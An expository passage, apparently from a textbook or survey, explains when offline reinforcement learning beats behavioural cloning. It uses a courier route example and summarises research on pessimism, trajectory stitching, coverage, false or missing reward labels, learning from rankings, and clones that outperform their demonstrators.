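If the courier's log has an on-time column, the firm can estimate how reliable each road is and choose the better one. Offline reinforcement learning does the same for long tasks, using a fixed dataset with rewards to search for a high-return policy without trying anything new.

Picking the action with the highest estimate is risky because that estimate is often high by luck. Suppose the courier also tried a third road twice and was on time both times. A naive learner would use that road for every delivery because its recorded on-time rate is 100 per cent. If this were a mistake, a learner that could experiment would soon discover it, but an offline learner can't collect new data.

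### A pessimistic update

The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimates for actions with few records. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse an algorithm that repeats this update for every state and action:

Q(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here r̂ is the average recorded reward, and b is a penalty that shrinks as the number of records n(s, a) grows. P̂ is the share of recorded transitions that led to each next state s′, and V(s′) is the largest Q in that state. All values start at zero. Once they stop changing, the learned policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

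The courier makes only one decision per trip, so the last term is zero. With a simple penalty of 0.5/√n, the update gives these values in world A:

| Road | Trips | On-time rate | Penalty | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 80 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Side road | 20 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Third road | 2 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The learner chooses the side road. The third road may be better, but two trips are too few to show it. Kumar and colleagues use a penalty that also depends on how much the value of the next state varies. They prove that, with high probability, the estimated values never exceed the true values of the learned policy. The learner is therefore unlikely to overrate the policy it chooses, though it may overlook a good one.

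Only r̂ carries information about the task in this update. If the log has no on-time column, the update can still run on the record counts and transitions, but Q is just minus the penalty. The learner picks the highway in both worlds because the highway has the most records. In a longer task, it would head for well-recorded states regardless of how good they were for the task. This can be useful if the demonstrator was skilled, and it helps explain why some offline learners succeed even with false rewards. If the designer also removes the penalty, every Q stays at zero and all policies tie.

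Counting records is impractical when the states are camera images. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead trains a neural network to give lower values to actions that the data do not support. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two other approaches. One keeps the learned policy close to the demonstrator's, and the other learns values only from actions in the dataset. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) takes the second approach, then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than usual for their state.

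### Joining parts of different trajectories

An offline learner can do better than every trajectory in its dataset. Suppose a courier drives from a depot to a hub and then to a customer on two days, taking different roads each day.

| | Depot to hub | Hub to customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Tuesday | 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |

The reward is minus the number of minutes, with no discounting. Each road has one record, so the penalties are equal and do not affect the choice. At the hub, the two roads are worth −30 and −10, so V(hub) is −10. At the depot, Monday's road is worth −10 − 10 = −20 and Tuesday's is worth −25 − 10 = −35. The learned policy takes Monday's first road and Tuesday's second, for a total of 20 minutes.

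Researchers call this stitching. A clone would choose each recorded road half the time and average 37.5 minutes. Copying only the better day would take 35 minutes.

Stitching relies on the Markov property. If Tuesday's second road was fast only because the courier reached the hub after rush hour, the combined route may take longer than 20 minutes. Adding the time of day to the state would prevent this error, but Monday's and Tuesday's visits to the hub would then be different states, so the learner could no longer join the two routes.

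Some methods estimate the value of each action under the demonstrator's policy and shift the policy towards the better actions only once. One step of improvement is enough to find the 20-minute route, but it can miss a good first move that the demonstrator usually followed with a bad second one. Suppose a shortcut reaches a junction in 5 minutes. The correct turn from there takes another 5 minutes and the wrong turn takes 60, and the courier turned the wrong way nine times out of ten. The shortcut therefore averages 59.5 minutes in the demonstrations, although it could take 10. A learner finds the 10-minute route only if it corrects the turn first and then reconsiders the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues prove that several rounds of improvement can beat one by a margin that grows with the number of useful rounds.

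### Measuring how well the data cover the best policy

How much the learner can improve depends on whether the dataset contains what the best policy would do. Kumar and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, C*, which they take from earlier work by Rashidinejad and colleagues. It is the smallest number for which

d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C* for every state and action,

where d* is the share of its time that the best policy spends on a state-action pair and μ is that pair's share of the dataset. If the best policy itself produced the data, C* is 1. If the data omit something the best policy does, no finite C* exists.

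In world A, the best policy always takes the side road, which makes up 20 per cent of the original log, so C* = 1/0.2 = 5. In world B, it always takes the highway, so C* = 1/0.8 = 1.25. The same routes give different coefficients because C* depends on which policy is best, so nobody can calculate it from the reward-free log alone.

Kumar and colleagues compare cloning with pessimistic learning in tasks whose returns are at most 1, such as a robot task that ends in success or failure. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

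- (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N for cloning
- √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N for pessimistic learning with rewards.

Here |S| is the number of states, H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and N is the number of recorded transitions, not trajectories. The term (C* − 1)H/2 is an upper bound on the demonstrator's shortfall, which a clone inherits even with more data. The term |S|H/N accounts for states missing from the dataset. If each of n demonstrations has about H transitions, that term is about |S|/n, which does not depend on the horizon. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' finding that longer tasks need not be harder to copy.

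Suppose that |S| = 100, H = 50 and C* = 1.01. Then each state-action pair that the best policy visits appears in the dataset at least 99 per cent as often as it would if that policy had collected all the data.

| Recorded transitions | Bound for cloning | Bound for pessimistic learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 1.216 |
| 100,000 | 0.300 | 0.275 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.255 | 0.076 |
| Unlimited | 0.250 | 0 |

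With 10,000 transitions, cloning has the smaller bound. The bound for pessimistic learning is at least 1, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 1. Beyond about 81,000 transitions, pessimistic learning has the smaller bound, and more data barely improves the one for cloning.

These are upper bounds, so a clone may lose almost nothing if the demonstrator's rare departures from the best policy are harmless. A smaller upper bound does not prove that a method performs better on a given task, and the omitted constants could move the crossover far in either direction.

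### When the demonstrator is already optimal

At C* = 1 the permanent term in the cloning bound disappears. With a million transitions and the same values of |S| and H, the bound is 0.005 for cloning and 0.076 for pessimistic learning. Cloning has the lower bound because it assumes the demonstrator chose the best actions, which the reward-based learner has to identify from a limited sample.

Kumar and colleagues also prove a lower bound for this case, adapting the argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. For any learner, with or without rewards, some task with an optimal, deterministic demonstrator makes the expected shortfall at least a constant times |S|H/N. Cloning matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, so rewards give no worst-case advantage. The loss comes from states that the demonstrations never reached. The dataset records no rewards there either, so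 without further assumptions both kinds of learner have to guess.

C* can exceed 1 even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. For example, if a robot starts from different positions than the demonstrator did, it will spend its time in different places under the best policy. Rewards can then help the robot choose among the recorded actions.

How much reward labels help also depends on how many of the task's states are critical, Kumar and colleagues' term for states where only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing a wide room can take many directions and still reach the door, but it has to steer precisely through the doorway. In the open room, a learner with reward labels can pick any direction that the rewards indicate is good enough, while a clone reproduces the demonstrator's mixture of directions, including the occasional bad one. At the doorway, both learners need the same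 precise action.

One reward-based method provably does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, if critical states take up at most 1/H of a trajectory of length H, or about one step. The proof also assumes that the dataset visits each state as often as the best policy does and contains enough examples of every action in every state. A careful expert would not produce such data, because it has to include bad actions. On a cliff path, where any wrong step is fatal, every state is critical and this advantage disappears.

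### Expert demonstrations against noisy ones

Kumar and colleagues first tested these ideas on small grids with one critical state, three critical states, or a cliff edge along the whole route. Cloning did best on optimal data. The reward-based methods did much better than cloning when the starting position changed, and their lead grew as the researchers mixed in more random behaviour.

They then compared cloning with CQL on simulated robots. The table gives success rates as percentages. The first three columns use expert demonstrations, and the last uses an equal amount of data from noisy experts, including failed attempts.

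| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Hammer, human demonstrations | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
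| Door, human demonstrations | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |

Without tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on seven of these eight tasks. The researchers improved it without trial runs by watching how its value estimates changed during training and adjusting the network. For example, when the estimates became extremely negative, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Tuned CQL beat cloning on most tasks, even though the researchers gave cloning an unfair advantage by reporting its best result from any point in training. Cloning kept its lead on the door task and in the large maze, although both methods nearly always failed in the maze.

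The largest gains came from replacing expert data with noisy data. A reward-based method can learn which actions to avoid from failed attempts that start near the right path, whereas behavioural cloning would copy those actions. The two methods used different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward labels, but it shows that data with rewards and varied mistakes can be more useful than the same amount of expert data.

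Kumar and colleagues support this with a bound that grows with √H instead of H. At the setting they highlight, however, the bound is about √H, which exceeds the maximum return of 1, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. A later paper, *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), also reports that a robot system benefits from failure data. The system's planner learns from both successful and failed demonstrations and, before the robot acts, rejects action sequences that are likely to fail.

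### The same games with and without outcomes

A more direct test is to train agents on the same records and let only some of them use the results. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlphaStar Unplugged* for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The records were 1.4 million games between people rated in the top 22 per cent, and the only reward was the final win, draw or loss.

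| Agent | How it used results | Elo rating | Wins against a built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Not at all | 1380 | 88% |
| Cloning with further training | Selected wins by top players for the second stage | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | Made actions that led to better positions more likely | 1548 | 98% |
| MuZero with search | Looked ahead for good positions during play | 1578 | 95% |

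MuZero's 198-point Elo lead over the clone means it has an expected score of about 76 per cent in games between them. The comparison probably understates what information about quality can add, because the clone already had some. Its training inputs included the player's rating, which the researchers set to the maximum when the clone played.

Access to results did not guarantee an improvement. Agents trained with plain Q-learning never beat the built-in opponent, and four other, more refined methods that estimated action values did no better than cloning. StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so the dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them. The successful agents started from a clone, estimated how often the human players went on to win from each position, and used this fixed estimate to improve the policy. When the actor-critic agent updated its estimate as its policy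 changed, its performance rose at first and then collapsed.

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on seven Atari games, where CQL beat a method that made only one round of improvement. Atari games have at most 18 actions, which may make errors in value estimates easier to control and explain part of the difference.

A win is also a poor measure of how well someone played. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a professional match. Training only on wins by highly rated players does not solve the problem by itself, because it leaves too little data. Each game supplies two records, one per player. A clone trained on the 32,447 records of such wins won 51 per cent of its games against the built-in opponent, compared with 84 per cent for one trained on all 2.8 million records. The further training in the table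 worked because it came after training on the full dataset.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a related comparison in chess. The researchers had a chess engine, Stockfish 16, label positions from human games in three ways. One network learned to predict the best move, which is cloning with the engine as the demonstrator. Another predicted the chance of winning from each position, and a third predicted the chance of winning after each legal move. The table shows the networks' Elo ratings relative to the clone.

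| Label | Same number of games | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Value of each legal move | +492 | +252 |

A position has many legal moves, so labelling every move produces about 30 times as many labels from the same games. With equal numbers of labels, the two kinds of value label performed about equally well, and both beat best-move labels by a wide margin. A best-move label does not show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses the game.

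The chess experiment provides less evidence than the StarCraft one about the effect of adding outcomes to human demonstrations, because all its labels came from the engine and none recorded what the human players did or who won. The networks that predict values also evaluate every legal move before choosing one, whereas the clone chooses in a single step. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training the clone on the engine's probabilities for all moves, instead of just its first choice, would largely close the gap.

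### Robot demonstrations

Most robot datasets favour successes, which leaves less room for improvement. Seohong Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control still relies mainly on cloning and other forms of imitation. Recent comparisons suggest this is reasonable when the data are good.

In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to make 16 simulated robots walk, most with two or four legs. They varied the quality of the data by recording the robots at different stages of earlier training. Both methods used a million steps per robot.

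| Data | Direction | Cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained robots | Forward | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| Fully trained robots | Backward | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| All stages of training | Forward | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| All stages of training | Backward | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| 70 per cent from early training | Forward | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| 70 per cent from early training | Backward | 41.4 | 38.7 |

Rewards made almost no difference on expert data. They helped on three of the four mixed datasets, but cloning did better on the fourth, so reward-based learning does not always have an advantage when demonstrations are poor.

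Sharing one network across robots also caused problems that rewards could not solve. On the forward dataset with mostly early data, IQL scored 54 for one humanoid trained separately and 6 when it shared the network, while sharing raised a four-legged robot's score from 14 to 52. Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting updates, where a change that helps one robot harms another. Training similar robots in groups reduced the conflict.

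In *MAC-v2*, Kwanyoung Park and Levine (2026) compared cloning with newer reward-based methods on simulated robot arms that learn from camera images. The demonstrations were mostly successful, and all four methods in the table predict chunks of actions. The figures are success rates, given as percentages.

| Task | Cloning | QC | QC-IFQL | MAC-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
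| Can | 97 | 97 | 92 | 95 |
| Square | 68 | 55 | 55 | 72 |
| LIBERO-10 | 80 | 77 | 78 | 80 |

MAC-v2 generates several chunks with a clone and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It learns these values by simulating long sequences of future steps with a model of the environment. Its four-point lead on Square is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was 21 points for cloning and 10 for MAC-v2. Two older reward-based methods scored at most 51 per cent on Lift and almost zero on everything else.

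*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests two reasons why a sophisticated offline method may fail to beat cloning: the dataset may contain too little information for improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates. The first reason fits the LIBERO-10 result. Kwanyoung Park and Levine found that its demonstrations mostly show one way of doing each task, so the clone produces similar candidate actions and MAC-v2 has little to choose between. More varied data might help there. Kumar and colleagues, however, improved CQL by tuning it on the same demonstrations, which points to errors in the value estimates.

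Larger gains on real robots have come from combining rewards with new data. *RL Token* (2026) describes RECAP, a method that trains a robot model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. RECAP estimates whether each action was better than expected and gives the better ones more influence in training. It more than doubled the rate at which robots completed tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Because RECAP alternates between offline training and collecting more attempts, the gain reflects both the rewards and the extra experience.

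## Learning from missing, wrong or partial reward labels

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that an offline learner with false reward labels often does better than a clone, even though it works towards the wrong goal. They replaced the rewards in public robot datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1, then ran standard offline algorithms on the altered data.

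### Good policies from false rewards

The researchers tested CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer, which predicts the next action given a target return. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a benchmark in which simulated bodies learn to run. The table gives ATAC's scores, where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from every stage of training up to that point, and "medium-expert" data from both a partly trained policy and an expert.

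| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

With every reward set to zero, ATAC scored higher than behavior cloning on 10 of the 15 datasets, though by less than a point on three of those 10. On three datasets, all from the one-legged hopper, it scored higher than it did when trained with the true reward.

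Part of this success comes from how the researchers prepared the data. Before training with false rewards, they deleted the transitions in which the hopper or walker fell over. On the random hopper data, this deletion alone raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, so it accounts for much of the apparent advantage of false rewards there. The deletion may also explain some of the failures. On the medium walker data, it lowered CQL's score with the true reward from 81.4 to 2.1, close to the 2.0 CQL scored with zero rewards.

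The researchers also tuned most of the algorithms, choosing among up to four settings by measuring true scores in trial runs. Someone without rewards could not have chosen settings this way.

Results were mixed on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks. ATAC inserted a peg successfully in 92 per cent of trials when trained with negated rewards and 82 per cent when trained with true rewards, compared with 58 per cent for cloning. On picking an object from a bin, ATAC with negated rewards succeeded in 37 per cent of trials, compared with 72 per cent for cloning.

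### How early endings act as labels

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world, where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Each trajectory ended when the agent touched lava or the time limit ran out. An agent that reached the key could stay there until the time limit.

A pessimistic learner gives low values to anything the data do not cover, including whatever would have happened after a trajectory stopped early. For example, if the time limit is 10 steps and the learner plans 20 steps ahead, it might count each unrecorded step as −1.

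| Trajectory | Steps covered | Total with zero rewards | Total with −0.5 per recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the key and stays | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| Wanders until the time limit | 10 | −10 | −15 |
| Touches lava at step 3 | 3 | −17 | −18.5 |

The learner heads for the key under both false rewards, but only if the penalty is large enough. If a false reward pays 0.5 per step for wandering and −0.5 at the key, wandering totals −5 and the key −10. With a penalty of 3 per unrecorded step, wandering falls to −25 and the key again has the higher total.

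Li and colleagues use the term "survival instinct" for an offline reinforcement learner's tendency to stay within the data in the long run. A policy trained by behavior cloning lacks this tendency. It copies the recorded actions, including those that led to lava a few steps later.

The missing reward information came from whoever decided when to stop recording. If the true goal had been to touch the lava, the same log would have led to the same policy, and that policy would have failed. The result is consistent with the proof that no method can rank policies from reward-free data alone. In the robot-arm experiments, the researchers marked the end of a trajectory when the arm reached its goal, which in effect labeled it a success. They note that the original data, where every trajectory has the same length, would not generally have had a helpful bias.

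### The positive-bias condition

Li and colleagues use a property of the data, positive bias, to state when false rewards are harmless. For each false reward in a given set, they consider the policies that never leave the data and select those that earn the most under that reward. The data have a positive bias of 1/ε if every selected policy has a true value within ε of the best possible. The full definition also allows for policies that meet these requirements only approximately. They prove that the learned policy is close to optimal if the data are positively biased, the data cover the best policy (so that C* is finite), and the algorithm is pessimistic enough.

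Data from an optimal, deterministic demonstrator meet the condition perfectly, because the only way to stay within the data is to do what the demonstrator did. Poor data can also meet it if the longer trajectories are better. The medium hopper data have this property because the hopper's score is almost proportional to how long it stays upright.

The condition fails when the data contain many ways to survive and some of them are bad. Every HalfCheetah trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. In the medium-expert dataset, the trajectories' scores range from 0 to nearly 100, and false rewards halved ATAC's score. More varied data, which usually helps when the reward is right, can therefore hurt when it is wrong. The condition also fails if an expert occasionally takes very bad actions, because the data then include those actions. A clone would rarely copy them, but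 a learner with a false reward might choose them every time.

Nobody can check the condition from a log that contains no rewards. Li and colleagues estimate a dataset's bias by training on false rewards and measuring the true returns of the resulting policies. They recommend running this test on benchmarks because an algorithm can score well on biased data without using the reward.

### Giving unlabelled data zero reward

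Often a small part of a dataset has correct rewards and the rest has none. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose giving every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, and then training on all the data. They call this unlabelled data sharing (UDS).

Suppose the courier works in world A, and the firm knows the outcome of a random tenth of the trips on each road. If it counts all the other trips as late, its estimated on-time rates fall from 0.70 to 0.07 for the highway and from 0.90 to 0.09 for the side road. Both estimates are far too low, but the side road still correctly ranks first. If the firm instead knows the outcomes of half the highway trips and a tenth of the side-road trips, the estimates become 0.35 and 0.09, and it wrongly picks the highway.

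The unlabelled records add nothing in a task with one decision, but in a longer task they show where actions lead, which makes the estimated transitions more accurate. Yu and colleagues derive a bound in which the error from false rewards grows in proportion to the horizon, while the error from too little data grows with the square of the horizon. UDS is therefore most useful in long tasks with few labelled records and many unlabelled ones.

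They tested this on the hopper with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. The last column shows the results when the learner had the true rewards for all the data.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | UDS | All true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
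| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Adding medium data to expert data lowered the score, but it did so just as much with the true rewards, so the zero rewards did not cause the drop. They did cause it when the researchers added random data to medium data, because true rewards would have improved the score. In the last row, the labelled data contained hardly any good behaviour, so the high score probably came more from the quality of the unlabelled data and from pessimism than from the labels.

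A refinement keeps only the unlabelled transitions to which the learner assigns high values compared with the labelled ones. It raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2 on medium and random data, and from 64.8 to 78.1 on expert and medium data.

The most striking gain came in a task where a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The score rose from 17.2 with the labelled data alone to 82.7 with UDS, close to the 83.1 achieved with true rewards. The robot was rewarded only for reaching the goal, so nearly all the zero labels were correct. A method that trained a network to predict the missing rewards scored 0. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes overestimates rewards and training then favours the actions with overestimated rewards, whereas a label of zero can never be too high.

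### Learning a reward by contrast

Some datasets have no reward labels at all, but someone has picked out a few good demonstrations from a large, mixed collection. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, turn this selection into a reward. Their method, ORIL, trains a network R(s) to output 1 for states from the demonstrations and 0 for states from the unlabelled data. With equal weight on the two sets, the best possible network outputs

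R(s) = d_E(s) / (d_E(s) + d_U(s)),

where d_E and d_U are the shares of time that the demonstrations and the unlabelled trajectories spend in state s. If a block is in its slot for 10 per cent of the demonstrations' steps and 2 per cent of the others, that state gets a reward of 0.83. A starting position that is equally common in both gets 0.5. ORIL then labels all the data with R and runs an offline learner that copies only the actions it judges better than its own.

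Some unlabelled trajectories are successful too, and the training target for their states is still 0. A flexible network may learn to tell the two sets apart by irrelevant visual details, and give those successes no reward. Żołna and colleagues correct for this using the identity

average loss on unlabelled states = η × loss on successes + (1 − η) × loss on failures,

where η is the share of successes among the unlabelled states. The demonstrations supply the loss on successes, so the loss on failures follows by subtraction, provided that η is known or well estimated.

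The researchers tested ORIL on a simulated robot arm that learned from images, with 8,000 episodes per task. The table gives average returns on two of the four tasks, out of a possible 400.

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| ORIL | 214 | 257 |
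| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

ORIL beat both clones on all four tasks, but on Slide it scored well below an agent trained with the true rewards. When the researchers doubled the dataset for a simulated walking task by adding poor episodes, ORIL's score barely changed, from 829 to 836, while the score of a clone trained on all the data fell from 396 to 248.

The reward information came from the choice of demonstrations. In these experiments, the researchers used the true rewards to find successful episodes, took a small random sample of them as demonstrations, and then discarded the rewards. In practice, a person would have to recognise good episodes. The learned reward also measures only what is more common in the demonstrations than in the rest of the data. If the demonstrations all took place in the morning, a network could learn to reward morning light.

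### Filtering by success

A simpler use of success flags is to delete the failures and clone the rest. Developers often filter a language model's training answers for correctness in this way. With unlimited data, the filtered clone learns

π(a | s, success) ∝ π_D(a | s) × P(success | s, a).

The filtered clone still favours whatever the demonstrator did often. In world A, 56 of the 74 punctual trips used the highway, so the clone takes the highway 76 per cent of the time instead of 80. It is on time for 74.9 per cent of deliveries, compared with the courier's 74. The firm can use the same flags to work out that the side road is 90 per cent reliable, but only if it keeps the late trips, because it has to divide the punctual trips on each road by all the trips there.

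Filtering works better when outcomes depend on skill rather than luck, because success is then better evidence that the actions were good. Filtering also leaves less data to train on. In the ORIL experiments, cloning only the demonstrations helped on Slide but hurt on Stack banana, where 298 of the 8,000 episodes were demonstrations.

### Learning from rankings

A ranking says which of two trajectories is better without giving either a score. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns a reward from such comparisons. A network assigns a reward to each state, and adding these up gives a predicted return G for each trajectory. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is then

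exp(G_j) / (exp(G_i) + exp(G_j)).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed rankings as likely as possible. To get more examples, the researchers cut the trajectories into short clips and gave each clip the rank of its trajectory. A reinforcement learning agent then trains in the environment using the learned reward.

Rankings can rule out rewards that demonstrations alone cannot. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, but it gives every comparison a probability of one half, so any reward that orders the trajectories correctly fits better. Rankings can also separate the low-stakes and high-stakes rewards from the earlier two-state example, which predict identical behaviour. Under the low-stakes reward, staying in state 1 for one step (−0.22) ranks above moving from state 2 to state 1 (−0.69). Under the high-stakes reward, the move is worth 9.31 and ranks above staying,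 so a person's ranking of the two steps would show which reward is right.

Brown and colleagues report that T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration on simulated robots and Atari games. For the robots, the demonstrations came from the early stages of an agent's training, and the researchers ranked them by their true returns. T-REX also worked when some of the rankings were wrong, and when the rankings came only from watching a beginner improve over time.

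To do better than every demonstration, a learner must extrapolate, and rankings do not determine how. Suppose three routes took 50, 40 and 30 minutes and crossed one, two and three bridges respectively, and the fastest ranks highest. A reward for speed and a reward for crossing bridges both fit this ranking, but a 60-minute detour over six bridges would score lowest under the first and highest under the second. More varied demonstrations would help, as would a network that happens to be biased towards the right explanation.

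*TROFI* (2025) combines T-REX with offline learning. A person ranks only some of the trajectories. The method learns a reward from those rankings and uses it to label the whole dataset.

Another method, D-REX, produces rankings without asking anyone for them. It trains a clone, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this assumption may not hold in complex tasks. The assumption fails even for the courier in world A. Replacing the courier's choices with coin tosses raises the on-time rate from 74 to 80 per cent, because the courier favours the worse road. In world B the same noise lowers the rate from 86 to 80 per cent. The information D-REX adds to the demonstrations is an assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance, so it would give the same ranking in both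 worlds and be wrong in world A.

D-REX also ranks idle trajectories below the noisiest ones, on the assumption that random action is better than doing nothing. *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) adopts this ranking. In a test on a capture-the-flag game, the researchers withheld the better trajectories from training, and the learned reward still tracked true performance beyond the levels in the training data.

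*Imitating the Imperfect* infers each demonstrator's skill from a mixed dataset, without using rankings. This still needs an assumption linking behaviour to skill, because without recorded outcomes the data would look the same whichever demonstrators were the skilled ones.

### Known differences in skill

Sometimes an analyst knows how good the demonstrators are but not what they are trying to achieve. Suppose a second courier always takes the side road, and the firm knows that this courier is punctual at least as often as the first. Writing p_S and p_H for the on-time rates of the side road and highway, this means

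p_S ≥ 0.8 p_H + 0.2 p_S,

which simplifies to p_S ≥ p_H and rules out world B. If the firm also knows that the gap between the couriers is exactly 16 percentage points, the side road must be 20 points more reliable. It could still be 90 per cent against 70, or 60 against 40. Differences in skill can identify differences in value, but not the level.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) applies this idea to longer tasks. It proves that observing several weaker demonstrators alongside an optimal one can greatly reduce the set of rewards that fit the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require the optimal one. The analyst declares a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and the method rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would exceed its limit. Comparisons between trajectories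 can narrow the set further. The information about the reward comes from the declared limits, so the method may exclude the true reward if they are wrong.

These methods suit demonstrations from people who can do the task but do it imperfectly. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) instead studies competent people who have to use restrictive controls. Ranking their demonstrations shows which is best under the restriction, but an unrestricted robot may be able to do something that none of them shows.

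### When a copy outperforms its demonstrators

A faithful clone of one demonstrator cannot do much better than the original, but a clone of many demonstrators can sometimes outperform them, even with no information about outcomes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this in chess by training networks to predict the next character in records of human games, with the data limited to players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each record gave the game's result only after the last move, so the network could not use it to choose moves.

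The improvement depends on how the network picks its moves. The temperature τ changes each probability p to p^(1/τ), rescaled to sum to 1. At τ = 1, the network imitates the mixture of players. As τ approaches 0, it always plays the most common move. At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated below 1000 and the one trained on players rated below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

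Zhang and colleagues prove that the clone cannot outperform the best player at temperature τ = 1 in their basic model, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The clone's average reward is then the average of the players' rewards. Lowering the temperature makes the clone favour the moves that most players would choose. If each of three players finds the right move 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them find it 78 per cent of the time.

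The correct move can be the most common one without a majority, because mistakes may be spread over many alternatives. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature, but close to 20 per cent at a temperature of 1.

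In chess, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent on average across positions, and by more than 5 points in some of them. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, with different players making different blunders.

Here, the assumption that the most common action is the best one takes the place of the missing reward information. For the courier, low temperature means always taking the highway, which raises the on-time rate from 86 to 90 per cent in world B but lowers it from 74 to 70 per cent in world A.

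### Shared errors

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not just random mistakes. Stronger players' moves were also less varied in positions common enough to measure. These results come from only three datasets, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive, but they fit the theory that a vote cannot remove a mistake most of the voters make.

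*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation weakens a vote. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, then N votes are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes counts as more than 3.3.

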